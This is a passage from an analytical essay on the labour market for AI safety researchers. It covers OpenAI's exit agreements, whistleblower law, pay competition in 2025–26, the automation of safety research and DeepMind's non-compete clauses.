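*Superstar Extinction* (Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang, 2010) studied the co-authors of 112 eminent life scientists who died unexpectedly while still active, and compared them with the co-authors of similar scientists who had lived. After a death, the co-authors' quality-adjusted output of papers fell by 5% to 8% on average and did not recover. The effect depended more on how similar a co-author's research topics were to the dead scientist's than on whether the two had worked in the same place. This suggests that the co-authors had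 lost a source of ideas more than a helpful colleague nearby.

In a team of 25, a fall of 5% to 8% would be like losing one or two more researchers. The loss inside OpenAI may well have been larger, because the co-authors in that study usually had their own laboratories and grants, while Superalignment's members got their compute from managers and depended on their leaders to argue for it. The field's loss was probably smaller, because Leike kept publishing, whereas the scientists in the study had died. His former colleagues could still read his papers, even if they could no longer discuss unfinished ideas with him.

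A later study by Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), found that a star scientist's death can also open a field to newcomers. The star's collaborators published less in the field, but outsiders published more, and their papers were unusually likely to be highly cited. Something similar could happen at a company if younger staff are free to try other approaches. It seems less likely where the company has closed the team and reassigned its members, because newcomers need jobs and compute as much as a vacancy at the top.

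In *How Substitutable Are Workers?* (2022), Simon Jäger and Jörg Heining used German employment records to study ordinary firms after 34,000 unexpected worker deaths. On average, the surviving colleagues' wages rose and they became more likely to stay, which suggests that firms could not easily hire replacements and relied more on those who remained. The wage gains went to colleagues in the same occupation. When a manager or highly skilled worker died, colleagues in other occupations earned less, apparently because they were less productive without that person. Firms hired fewer outsiders and raised pay more where few people in the local market had the right skills.

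That last finding probably applies to safety teams, since few people had led a large alignment group in 2024. If so, OpenAI should have valued its remaining safety researchers more after the first resignations and worked harder to keep them, provided it wanted the work to continue. Evidence from worker deaths also cannot show what happens when someone leaves for a competitor. The competitor gains what the first company loses, and former colleagues may follow. Schulman, for example, took over Leike's responsibilities in May and joined him at Anthropic in August.

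### How the exit agreements worked

Leike could explain publicly why he resigned, but many employees who left before him had signed away their right to do so. OpenAI's exit papers contained a non-disparagement clause, which bars a former employee from criticising the company. Other companies use such clauses too, usually in return for severance pay. OpenAI instead made departing employees sign to keep equity they had already earned.

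Documents that Vox obtained in May 2024 show that departing employees received a "general release", a contract giving up legal claims against the company. Under the rules of the holding company that managed staff equity, they had 60 days to sign it or lose all their vested units, OpenAI's version of shares. In at least two cases, the papers themselves expired after seven days. An OpenAI representative refused one employee's request for another week to have them reviewed. Another employee heard that not signing "could impact your equity".

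Signing also barred the person from ever criticising OpenAI and required them to keep the agreement itself secret. According to the wording quoted in *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, anyone who broke these terms was liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur", with no upper limit.

One former employee refused to sign and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his units but told him that he could not take part in future tender offers. He would have had little chance of selling the units before any stock market listing.

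An invented example shows what this meant for someone leaving. A researcher has vested units worth $2.4 million and a salary of $350,000. She thinks there is a 50% chance that the company will cancel her units if she refuses to sign, so refusing has an expected cost of $1.2 million, more than three years' salary. Now the company promises never to cancel them but bars her from tender offers. She expects to wait six years for a stock market listing, and because of the delay and the risk she discounts the money by 15% a year. Her units are then worth

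$2.4 million / 1.15^6 ≈ $1.04 million

to her today. She has lost almost $1.4 million in value although the company has taken nothing away. In both versions, refusing makes financial sense only if she values her freedom to criticise OpenAI at well over $1 million, and her silence costs the company nothing because the units were already hers.

Vested shares normally don't affect a researcher's decision to stay, because she keeps them if she leaves. At OpenAI, she kept them only if she signed the exit agreement. Anyone willing to sign could leave as freely as before, so the agreement did little to keep people in their jobs. It did make it expensive to leave and then speak openly, which people with serious concerns about safety had the most reason to do.

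OpenAI said it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity. Employees had no good way of knowing this because people who had signed could not discuss the agreement, so the threat was more convincing than the company's record justified.

### What became public and what OpenAI changed

Kokotajlo refused to sign, even though he expected to lose equity worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth, according to The New York Times. *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI* recounts that his refusal and his decision to talk to Vox made the practice public. Vox's first report appeared on 17 May 2024, the same day as Leike's criticism.

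Altman apologised the next day and said he had not known about the threat to equity. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the company had noticed it about a month earlier. Vox then published a separation letter signed by Kwon that set out the 60-day rule, along with the holding company's rules, which Altman had signed in April 2023. These documents show that the threat was part of the company's formal rules, not improvised by junior staff. Altman still may not have known about it, since executives sometimes sign long documents without reading every clause.

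On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. It also dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released people who had signed earlier, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). The exception applied where the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. A spokesperson told Vox that former staff had always been able to sell at the same price as others and that OpenAI did not expect this to change. The statement was weaker than a promise, because the company's rules still let it choose who took part in a sale.

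The release did not immediately restore people's ability to speak. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that more than 500 people might have signed, but only five had publicly reported a release when it was written. One former employee who received the release email explained that it lifted the ban on criticism but not the duty to keep the agreement secret, so he thought he could not mention his release. He asked OpenAI for permission, and the company gave it.

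Some people doubted that the clause had mattered much. A former employee who had moved to METR, an organisation that tests AI models, said the risk of a financial penalty had never affected their decisions. They thought confidentiality rules did more to prevent criticism, as did the fear that a company would cooperate less with them or make life harder for friends still working there. Many researchers also prefer to be seen as neutral experts. OpenAI's changes left these pressures in place. Even so, because of the clause, the silence of people who left before May 2024 is not a safe sign that they were satisfied.

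### Whistleblower protection

The next step was to seek legal protection. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the dangers that worried them were not illegal. In August, Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) asked OpenAI for its revised agreements and the number of employees who had sought to disclose information to federal authorities. The following year he introduced a federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers.

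California acted first, with SB 53, a law on frontier AI that came into force in January 2026. It protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers of the most powerful models may not use a contract or policy to stop these employees from reporting dangers, or punish them for doing so. The employees need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident caused, for example, by a weapon built with a model's help or a model that escapes its developer's control.

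A protected employee can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and tell the person who made the report every month what they have done about it. If an employee shows in court that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

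SB 53 would have given some of OpenAI's staff limited help in 2024. A researcher with evidence of a catastrophic danger could now report it to the attorney general whatever an exit agreement said, though the law refers to employees and is less clear about people who have already left. It less clearly covers a report about the missing compute, because a shortage of chips for long-term research is hardly a specific danger in itself. But SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, and an employee might argue that the unfulfilled promise of 20% was one.

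The law does not protect public criticism of the company, which is what Leike and Kokotajlo did. It does not cover disclosures to reporters, so a company may still ask departing staff to give up the right to speak to them. The law also does little for most ethics staff, because biased software or misuse of personal data will rarely meet the definition of a catastrophic risk.

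## The bidding for AI researchers in 2025 and 2026 and the price of a safety researcher

Pay played little visible part in the departures from OpenAI's safety teams in 2024. In the summer of 2025, Meta began offering some AI researchers tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to join a new laboratory, and its rivals improved their terms. The best-known offers were for work on making AI models more capable, but they matter to safety teams because many safety researchers could do the same jobs.

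### What Meta offered

In mid-2025 Meta paid billions of dollars for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and put its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of Meta's AI efforts. Wang and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, then recruited from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Apple for the new Meta Superintelligence Labs. Their offers included large cash bonuses and payments for the equity that recruits would lose by leaving, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. By August, when Meta froze hiring in its AI division, it had hired more than 50 researchers and engineers, according to a Wall Street Journal report that HR Dive cites.

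Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* (2025) collected the best-known figures from The Wall Street Journal, The New York Times, Bloomberg and other press reports. Meta has not confirmed any of them.

| Recruit | Reported offer | Origin of the figure | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Tulloch, Thinking Machines Lab | Up to $1.5 billion over at least six years | The Wall Street Journal | Meta: "inaccurate and ridiculous" |
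| Matt Deitke, Allen Institute for AI | $250 million over four years, up to $100 million of it in the first | The New York Times | Meta declined to comment |
| Ruoming Pang, Apple | Tens of millions a year, later put at over $200 million in total | Bloomberg | Meta declined to comment |
| Lucas Beyer and two colleagues, OpenAI | Signing bonuses of $100 million | Several press reports | Beyer: "fake news" |

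The $100 million figure came from a competitor of Meta, OpenAI's Sam Altman, who said on a podcast that Meta had offered many of his staff signing bonuses of that size and even more in yearly pay (Fortune, 2025). Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that Altman was "being dishonest" (Shibu, 2025). But Bosworth also said that Meta had offered some new hires $100 million in total compensation, according to a Wired report cited in *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*.

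The two accounts differ mainly over when the money arrives. A recruit who gets $100 million on signing is rich even if the job goes badly, while one who gets the same sum in shares over four years has to stay to collect most of it and could end up with much less if the share price falls. Wired also reported that shares in the first year vested immediately, which would put some of Meta's offers between the two. According to OODA Loop, a Meta spokesman replied that people had misrepresented the size and structure of the packages.

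The company's accounts are firmer evidence, though they don't show what any one person earned. According to Meta (2026), the cost of paying staff in shares rose 22%, from $16.7 billion in 2024 to $20.4 billion in 2025, while the number of employees grew by 6%. In the last quarter of 2025, it was 38% higher than a year earlier. Meta also told investors that pay would be the second-largest cause of rising costs in 2026, after computing infrastructure, because of spending on technical staff.

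By a rough calculation, 50 recruits who each received $200 million in shares over four years would cost Meta $2.5 billion a year, or $625 million a quarter. These accounts show a rise of about $1.6 billion in the last quarter, which is large enough to include packages of that size. The rise could also have a less dramatic explanation, because Meta hired several thousand other people and may have raised pay for existing staff. On this evidence, a few packages above $100 million over several years are believable. The $1.5 billion offer is the most doubtful of the reported figures.

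### How rivals answered

OpenAI improved its pay in response to Meta, according to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*. New employees at technology companies normally wait twelve months before they own any of their equity. OpenAI also cut this wait to six months in April 2025 and decided in December to end it, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, made a similar change in the summer of 2025. OpenAI's April cut came before Meta's offers became public, so Meta was not the only source of pressure.

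*Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025) reports that OpenAI said it ended the waiting period for equity so that new staff could take risks without fear of losing their jobs before they received any. Suppose a $1.2 million grant vests evenly over four years, at $25,000 a month. Someone who left after eleven months would get nothing under the old rule, but would keep $275,000 with monthly vesting and no waiting period. The change makes it easier to recruit people, but it also means they lose less money if they leave in their first year.

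Other companies also let researchers get their money sooner. Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup*, reported that Google and Meta had given AI researchers shares they could sometimes sell within months. OpenAI and Anthropic could not do that as easily while they were private, but both had talked about listing their shares within a year or two. A tender offer like the one Anthropic planned in 2026 lets employees sell some of their shares before a listing.

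Younger companies found this hard to match. Thinking Machines Lab, which Mira Murati founded after leaving OpenAI, had raised about $2 billion, but three members of its founding team returned to OpenAI in January 2026. A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and Goldman that the departures had "more to do with money than otherwise" and described "insane packages". The researcher also said some staff had been frustrated with the startup's product plans, and Kahn and Goldman thought limited computing power might also have contributed.

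Large offers did not always determine where people worked. Tulloch turned Meta down before joining it late in 2025. Geo News' *OpenAI hires Meta AI researcher who previously led Apple's models team* reports that Pang left Meta for OpenAI after about seven months. OpenAI had been pursuing him for several months, so it must have started soon after he joined Meta. Some OpenAI staff told Wired that they were weighing Meta's money against how much they could achieve there, and several expected to achieve more at OpenAI. The value these people placed on their work affected whether they would move, even though they were not choosing between safety and capabilities research.

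### The superstar effect

Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) roughly estimates, from news reports and a salary website, that the best-paid researchers at frontier labs earn more than ten times as much as most of their colleagues. The essay uses the superstar effect, a term from the economist Sherwin Rosen, to explain why a company might pay this much for someone only slightly better than the next candidate.

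The effect occurs only when one person's work can reach a large market and a company can't make up for lower quality by hiring more people. A plumber can't reach a large market because he can fix only one sink at a time. A sprinter like Usain Bolt meets both conditions. He won the 100 metres at the 2012 Olympics by 0.12 seconds in front of an enormous audience, and no team of slightly slower runners could have replaced him.

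AI research meets the first condition because a few models serve almost a billion ChatGPT users, so one improvement can reach all of them. It may meet the second because computing power is scarce. In Epoch AI's example, a lab can run only ten large experiments at a time. A superstar gets useful insights from three of them, while a "merely very good" researcher gets insights from two. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much, because they get insights from the same two.

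In money terms, the example shows how a small difference in ability can become a large difference in pay. Suppose a very good researcher earns $1 million and each extra insight is worth $20 million to the company. The superstar produces one more insight, so the company could pay them up to $21 million, even though their output is only 50% higher. If the company had a much smaller market and the insight were worth $200,000, it could sensibly pay at most $1.2 million.

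This depends on the assumption that very good researchers all find the same insights. Suppose instead that each has an independent 20% chance of learning something from any experiment. Two of them together would learn something from

1 − 0.8² = 36%

of the experiments, more than the superstar's 30%, and would cost only $2 million. Real researchers probably fall somewhere between these cases, since they share training and ideas but notice different things. The more their insights differ, the less reason a company has to pay a superstar price.

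The race between AI companies raises researchers' pay further. If being the first company to automate much of human work were worth $1 trillion, a researcher who raised a company's chance of being first by a hundredth of a percentage point would be worth $100 million to it. But some of that gain would come at a rival's expense. If the rival hired an equally good researcher, the two hires would cancel out, and each company would have spent $100 million without improving its chance. Epoch AI compares this with high-frequency traders, who spend huge sums to trade slightly faster than one another with almost no benefit to society.

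High pay may also have other causes. Top researchers know the results of expensive experiments that competitors have not run, and many manage teams. Companies may also overestimate how much individual researchers matter. The reported offers suggest that no single explanation covers everyone. Pang ran a team of roughly 100 people at Apple (Gurman 2025, *Apple loses its top AI models executive to Meta's hiring spree*), so Meta was partly paying for a manager. Deitke was 24 and came from a research institute, so he probably had fewer commercial secrets to bring. His offer better fits the superstar effect or a company overestimating his importance.

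A safety researcher's work can reach just as many people, since a better way of stopping a model from deceiving its users helps everyone who uses it. But the company may gain only part of that benefit, as with an ethics team, so it has less reason to pay a superstar price for safety work. It may still have to pay one if a rival wants the same person for capabilities research.

### The same skills in both kinds of work

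Companies often look for the same skills in safety researchers as in other AI researchers. One is reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Science* is a safety job that involves using reinforcement learning to make models follow instructions and report their own mistakes. Its *Research Engineer/Research Scientist, RL/Reasoning* is a job on the team behind the company's reasoning models, which also uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI describes the second job as advancing both "alignment and capabilities".

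The overlap extends to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. OpenAI wants its *Researcher, Pretraining Safety*, who works on making models safer from the start, to have developed or scaled up pretraining designs. It wants similar experience from its *Researcher, Training*, who designs more intelligent models. Even its *Researcher, Alignment*, who designs ways for people to supervise AI, needs strong skills in building large machine learning systems.

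Experience with reinforcement learning is an advantage for both Anthropic's alignment post and its *Research Engineer, Machine Learning (Horizons)* job, which is on the team that improves its models' coding and reasoning. But Anthropic wants alignment applicants to know something about safety research, while the Horizons team looks for more skill in building software systems. A good engineer could probably make up either gap within months.

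Because of this overlap, a company cannot set safety pay solely by what safety work is worth to it. Safety researchers who earn much less than their colleagues in capabilities research can move to a rival or to another team at the same company. Some will accept less because they care about the work, so safety pay can be somewhat lower. The overlap also limits how far safety pay can rise above capabilities pay, because capabilities researchers can move into safety work.

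Lilian Weng's career shows that these skills transfer to other AI work. She led safety systems at OpenAI and later co-founded Thinking Machines Lab, which she left in 2026, saying that being a co-founder was affecting her health and that she wanted a more focused job. Days later, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, The Information reported that she was returning to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems.

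Her career shows that someone who has led safety work can be a strong candidate for one of the most ambitious kinds of capabilities research. Her move does not show that money draws people out of safety research, because nobody has reported what OpenAI offered her and she had already left her safety post. The new work may also involve safety. *Research Engineer / Research Scientist / AI Systems Engineer, RSI*, an OpenAI advertisement for the self-improvement team, mainly describes automating research, but the job includes measuring how automation affects the safety of AI systems that OpenAI uses internally.

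### Advertised pay for safety and capabilities posts

If safety and capabilities researchers share a market, their advertised salaries should be similar. The table compares research and engineering posts in San Francisco, some of which can also be done elsewhere. Two come from reposts of the companies' advertisements: OpenAI's *Researcher, Context* (2026), for a job training AI agents, and Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Machine Learning (Reinforcement Learning)*, a later version of the Horizons post. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, RL Engineering* (2025), which the company updated in August 2026, is for building the systems that train its models.

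| Company | Post | Type | Advertised salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Alignment science | Safety | $250,000–$445,000 |
| OpenAI | Pretraining safety | Safety | $295,000–$445,000 |
| OpenAI | Alignment | Safety | $295,000–$500,000 |
| OpenAI | Agent training | Capabilities | $250,000–$380,000 |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and reasoning | Capabilities | $295,000–$445,000 |
| OpenAI | Recursive self-improvement | Capabilities | $295,000–$445,000 |
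| OpenAI | Model training | Capabilities | $300,000–$600,000 |
| Anthropic | Alignment science | Safety | $350,000–$500,000 |
| Anthropic | Reinforcement learning research | Capabilities | $500,000–$850,000 |
| Anthropic | Reinforcement learning engineering | Capabilities | $500,000–$850,000 |

OpenAI advertises almost the same pay for safety and capabilities work. The salary midpoints for its five safety posts, including the agent safety and frontier risk posts described at the start, average $385,000, compared with $376,000 for its four capabilities posts. The highest advertised salary is $600,000 for capabilities research and $500,000 for safety.

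OpenAI's salaries for safety and capabilities jobs also seem to move together. The October version of OpenAI's *Researcher, Pretraining Safety* (2025) offered $310,000 to $460,000. Taro's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist, RL*, a repost of an OpenAI capabilities advertisement, listed the same range. Both jobs now pay $295,000 to $445,000. The company probably uses one pay scale for many research engineers, whatever the purpose of their work. A $15,000 drop during a bidding war is odd, unless the company is competing mainly through equity and bonuses.

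At Anthropic, by contrast, advertised pay rose much faster for reinforcement learning than for alignment in the first half of 2026. In January its alignment post offered $315,000 to $340,000, and its Horizons post, for reinforcement learning, offered $280,000 to $425,000. By March the alignment range had risen to $350,000 to $500,000, and Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026), a repost from the end of June, gave the same range. By then the renamed Horizons post offered $500,000 to $850,000, so its minimum equaled the alignment maximum. The midpoint had risen by 30% for alignment and by 92% for reinforcement learning, which widened the gap between them from $25,000 to $250,000.

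This gap is striking at a company that presents safety as its purpose. Anthropic may be able to pay less for alignment work because more people want to do it for its own sake, which would make the $250,000 a compensating differential. The reinforcement learning posts may also be for more senior people, although the requirements do not look much stricter. Anthropic asks for at least four years of software engineering for the engineering post and "significant" experience for the alignment post. It could also make up the difference by giving alignment researchers more equity, which the advertisements would not show.

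### What advertisements leave out

The size of the equity grant is the most important omission. Two jobs could both advertise a salary of $400,000 while one came with $300,000 of shares a year and the other with $3 million. According to Meta's accounts, its share-based pay in 2025 averaged about $260,000 for each of its 78,865 employees, including people in sales and administration. AI researchers presumably receive much more.

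Advertisements also omit signing bonuses, later equity grants and any rise in the share price. A researcher who joined OpenAI or Anthropic several years ago may have earned far more than someone starting the same job today, because the shares were worth much less when the company granted them. The posted ranges probably don't cover the most sought-after researchers, since companies approach them directly and negotiate their pay. The similar salaries in OpenAI's advertisements are therefore good evidence that it pays ordinary safety and capabilities researchers on the same scale, but weak evidence about total pay for the most sought-after researchers.

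Pay is much lower outside companies. Epoch AI estimates from US survey data that a postdoc earns roughly $50,000 a year, a seventh of the lowest salary in Anthropic's alignment range. Professors earn more than postdocs, but the gap between universities and industry is also large among the best-paid researchers. Non-profits and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, have no shares to grant, so even if they matched a frontier lab's salary, they would leave out what may be the larger part of the pay. Independent organisations may therefore find it easier to attract people who already have valuable shares to sell than people who have just started at a frontier lab.

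### The price of staying

In a hypothetical case, a safety researcher earns a salary of $425,000 and has $2.4 million of unvested equity, vesting over the next three years. A rival offers her a capabilities job with a salary of $675,000 and $6 million of equity that vests evenly over four years. The salaries are the midpoints of Anthropic's ranges for alignment and reinforcement learning, but the equity figures are invented.

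Over the next three years she would receive $4.5 million of the rival's equity. To stay, she must value the safety work over the rival's work by at least

(s₂ − s₁) + (g − u) / T

a year, where s₁ and s₂ are her present and offered salaries, u is her unvested equity, g is the rival's equity that vests in the same period, and T is the number of years. Here this comes to

$250,000 + ($4.5 million − $2.4 million) / 3 = $950,000.

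If she stays, she gives up 44% of the rival's yearly pay of $2.175 million. There is evidence that researchers accept about 20% less pay for the freedom to publish, but 20% of the rival's pay is $435,000, less than half of what she would give up. To accept the full loss, she would have to care about safety research far more than the average researcher cares about publishing. That is possible, especially if she thinks AI could cause a catastrophe, but a company would be unwise to assume it of everyone on the team.

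The share price can matter more than either salary. If her present company's shares double in value, her unvested equity rises to $4.8 million, and the extra value she must place on safety work to stay falls from $950,000 to $150,000 a year. A fast-growing private company may then keep her without a counter-offer. If the shares stay at their original price and the rival pays her for the $2.4 million in equity she would lose, as Meta did for some recruits, the rival's offer rises by $800,000 a year. She would then need to place an extra value of $1.75 million a year on safety work to stay.

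Her employer could match the original offer for $950,000 a year. Doing the same for a team of 25, about the size of OpenAI's Superalignment team when its leaders resigned, would cost $23.75 million a year. If only five of the 25 would have left, matching their offers would cost $4.75 million a year, but the company doesn't know in advance who they are. If it raises everyone's pay, it spends $4.75 million a year for each departure it prevents. If it matches only people who have outside offers, it gives the other 20 a good reason to look for one. Anthropic declined to match Meta's individual offers.

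Even matching pay for the whole safety team would be a small expense for a frontier lab. The computing power OpenAI promised Superalignment may have been worth more than $250 million a year, over ten times what matching the team's pay would cost. The larger problem is that capabilities researchers with the same skills could reasonably want the same raise, and giving it to 1,000 of them would cost $950 million a year. A company may therefore refuse to match an offer to a safety researcher even when it could easily afford that one raise.

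Computing power can also keep people, as Leike said of OpenAI's promise to Superalignment. If a reliable supply made the researcher's current work worth another $950,000 a year to her, she would stay at her present pay. The company would still pay for the chips, but the whole team could share them, and capabilities researchers could not cite the decision to argue for higher salaries.

### Whether automation will lower the price

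Some researchers expect the high pay to be temporary. According to Axios, they worry that AI systems will automate more of their work and weaken their bargaining power. That worry could lead people to leave safety research. The researcher in the example might normally turn down $950,000 a year, expecting that she could earn it later if she changed her mind. If she thinks the high offers will end within three years, refusing them costs her $2.85 million that she may never be able to earn again.

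Meta's chief financial officer said that output per engineer had risen by 30% since the start of 2025, mostly because of AI coding agents, according to Axios' *Zuck's vision for an AI-powered workforce* (2026). Zuckerberg said a "single, very talented person" could now complete some projects that used to need a large team. Meta (2026) told investors that its job cuts in May 2026 affected about 8,000 people. The cuts show that a company can bid heavily for a few people while reducing its workforce, though they do not show that AI replaced the employees who lost their jobs.

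Greater productivity can raise or lower pay, depending on which part of a job AI takes over. Suppose ten safety researchers spend 70% of their time building and running experiments and 30% deciding which experiments to run and what the results mean. AI then takes over all of the building and running. If the company wants the same number of projects, it needs only three of the ten. If it wants more projects, each researcher can direct more than three times as many as before, and the company may be willing to pay much more for someone with good judgement. Epoch AI expects something like this, with people who are good at directing large numbers of AI systems earning even more.

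AI can already do part of a safety researcher's job. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (August 2026) had AI agents work as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten kinds of failure in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their best methods worked better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Companies may soon have less need to pay people to search for fixes to failures they can measure clearly.

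That condition excludes much of safety research. An agent can try hundreds of methods and keep the best one when each attempt gets a reliable score. Nobody has such a score for whether people could safely supervise a system much smarter than themselves, which was the problem Superalignment worked on. The experiment also used small models, and a method that works on them may fail on a frontier model. The results are strong evidence that AI can solve well-defined problems, but they don't show who will define those problems.

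AI models have been much worse at judging research proposals. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) gave models 92 pairs of safety proposals and asked which in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. That is about 55 correct choices, where guessing would give 46. A model that guessed would do that well about one time in 25, and a lucky score is more likely when the best of several models is picked. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, newer models scored around chance or below.

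People disagreed with the experts' labels on nearly a quarter of the pairs, which also shows how hard this kind of judgement is. Some proposals may have been about equally good, and the experts may sometimes have been wrong. But the difference between people and models is large enough to matter when a company must choose a few projects from hundreds of ideas that AI agents can produce cheaply.

For now, automation seems more likely to widen the pay gap among safety researchers than to lower pay for all of them. Researchers who mainly run well-defined experiments face competition from AI agents, while those who can tell which problems are worth solving become more useful as experiments get cheaper. Many researchers learn this judgement by running experiments for several years, so companies that give all of that work to AI may later have trouble replacing the people who have it.

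## Google DeepMind: non-compete clauses, publication limits and a changed purpose

Meta and OpenAI competed for researchers mainly by paying more or paying sooner. Google DeepMind, based in London, could also make some of its staff wait before joining a rival, because British law sometimes permits non-compete clauses and California law does not. Around the same time, the company restricted what its researchers could publish and put more of its effort into Gemini, which made the job less attractive to some of them.

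### Six to twelve months of waiting

A non-compete clause bars a former employee from joining a rival for a set time. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) describes reports that DeepMind was enforcing clauses of six to twelve months on some of its AI researchers. These researchers still received their normal salaries while not working. No public figure shows how many people have such a clause.

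The arrangement resembles garden leave, a British practice in which someone who has resigned stays on the payroll through a long notice period without working. Legally, a person on garden leave is still an employee, whereas a non-compete takes effect after the job ends, and a British employer does not normally have to pay the former employee while it lasts. The effect on the researcher is much the same, because she cannot start her next job.

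British courts will not enforce a non-compete unless the employer shows it is reasonable, and they rarely accept one longer than twelve months, according to the Department for Business and Trade's *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025). DeepMind's longest clauses are close to that limit. But a clause can stop someone from taking a job without reaching a court. About half the people in one survey thought their employer would probably enforce a non-compete, and a worker who fights one and loses usually pays the employer's legal costs.

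A California law from 1872 voids almost any contract that stops a person from practising a lawful profession, trade or business. The main exceptions are for people who sell a business or leave a partnership. A Californian company can still sue a former employee for taking trade secrets, but it cannot stop her from joining a rival on the grounds that she might use them there.

### What the wait costs

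A non-compete lowers the value of a worker's outside option, because the better pay starts later. Suppose she compares jobs over T years, the clause lasts m years, she receives q a year while she waits, and the rival offers b a year. The offer is then worth an average of

(m × q + (T − m) × b) / T

a year. Take an invented London researcher who earns £600,000, of which £200,000 is salary and the rest equity that stops vesting when she resigns. A rival offers £900,000, and she looks three years ahead. With no clause she would gain £300,000 a year by moving. With a twelve-month clause on salary alone, the offer averages £667,000 and her gain shrinks to £67,000. If the twelve months were unpaid, the average would be exactly £600,000 and she would gain nothing. Her employer has done as much to keep her as a raise of £233,000 a year would do, and pays for it only if she leaves.

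The offer may also shrink while she waits. A rival wants her partly for what she knows about current methods, and if half of that knowledge goes out of date every six months, only a quarter is still useful after a year. The rival might prefer someone in California who can start next month. If the rival fixes the value of her equity grant now but sets the number of shares when she arrives, and the share price doubles while she waits, she gets half as many shares as she would have at today's price. At a company growing as fast as Anthropic, that could cost her more than the lost pay.

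Research on ordinary workers has found effects in the same direction. The Department for Business and Trade cites a 2019 study in which stronger enforcement of non-compete clauses made employees stay longer, especially in knowledge-intensive jobs, and join fewer young start-ups. A 2021 study found that stronger enforcement lowered earnings by as much as 4%. These are averages for workers who mostly have one employer bidding for them, so the effect on AI researchers could be much larger or smaller.

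Employers pay for non-competes when they recruit. If a candidate sees a 30% chance that she will later want to join a rival, and the wait would cost her £700,000, the clause has an expected cost of £210,000. She can reasonably ask for that much extra when she signs, and a Californian laboratory does not have to match it. Other people lose out too, since a researcher barred from every rival for a year is probably not studying any frontier model. That seems particularly wasteful in safety research, where a method that reaches a competitor makes the competitor's models safer. DeepMind could answer that its safety researchers also know how it trains Gemini and can't leave this knowledge behind.

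### British plans for reform

The British government has promised to change the law on non-compete clauses but has not yet said how. A previous government announced a three-month limit in 2023 but never introduced it. In its working paper of November 2025, the current government asked for views on limiting the length of the clauses, banning them completely, banning them below a salary threshold, or combining a ban below a threshold with a limit on length.

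Twenty-two founders and executives, including the heads of the AI companies ElevenLabs and Synthesia, then pressed for more in an open letter, reported in *End the non-competes! Tech bosses warn 'unfair' rules are choking UK growth* (Koopman, 2026). They wanted non-competes, long notice periods and garden leave all to be restricted. They called labour mobility "a classic collective action problem", because every company would like to hire freely but none wants to be the first to release its own staff from these restrictions.

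On 9 October 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the government would legislate so that non-competes no longer stopped promising start-ups from hiring. *City warns Burnham against scrapping non-compete clauses entirely* (Ingham, 2026) noted that the speech gave neither the scope of the law nor a timetable. Financial firms objected to a complete ban. *Legislation on Non-Compete Clauses* (Crane, 2026), a barristers' note from the same day, concluded that the government clearly intended to act but that nobody yet knew how. Law360's *Budget Offers Slim Clarity On UK's Employment Law Priorities* reported that the Budget later that month did little to clarify the plans.

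The likely reforms might not help frontier researchers much. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator, favoured a ban below a salary threshold and a time limit above it in its response to the *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts*. It reasoned that highly paid people can negotiate and afford a few months without work. AI researchers earn far more than any plausible threshold, so their non-compete clauses would be shortened rather than banned. With a limit of three months on full salary, the researcher in the example would keep £242,000 of her £300,000 gain.

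But companies can switch to other restrictions. Ward-Brennan (2026), in *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory*, argued that they would use more garden leave. The CMA cited a survey in which 62% of the businesses with non-competes already used garden leave, other restrictive terms or both. The switch would cost DeepMind very little, because it already pays people while they wait. Unless the new law also covers long notice periods, DeepMind's researchers could wait as long as before. Burnham did promise options on "the wider use of restrictive practices", which may include long notice periods.

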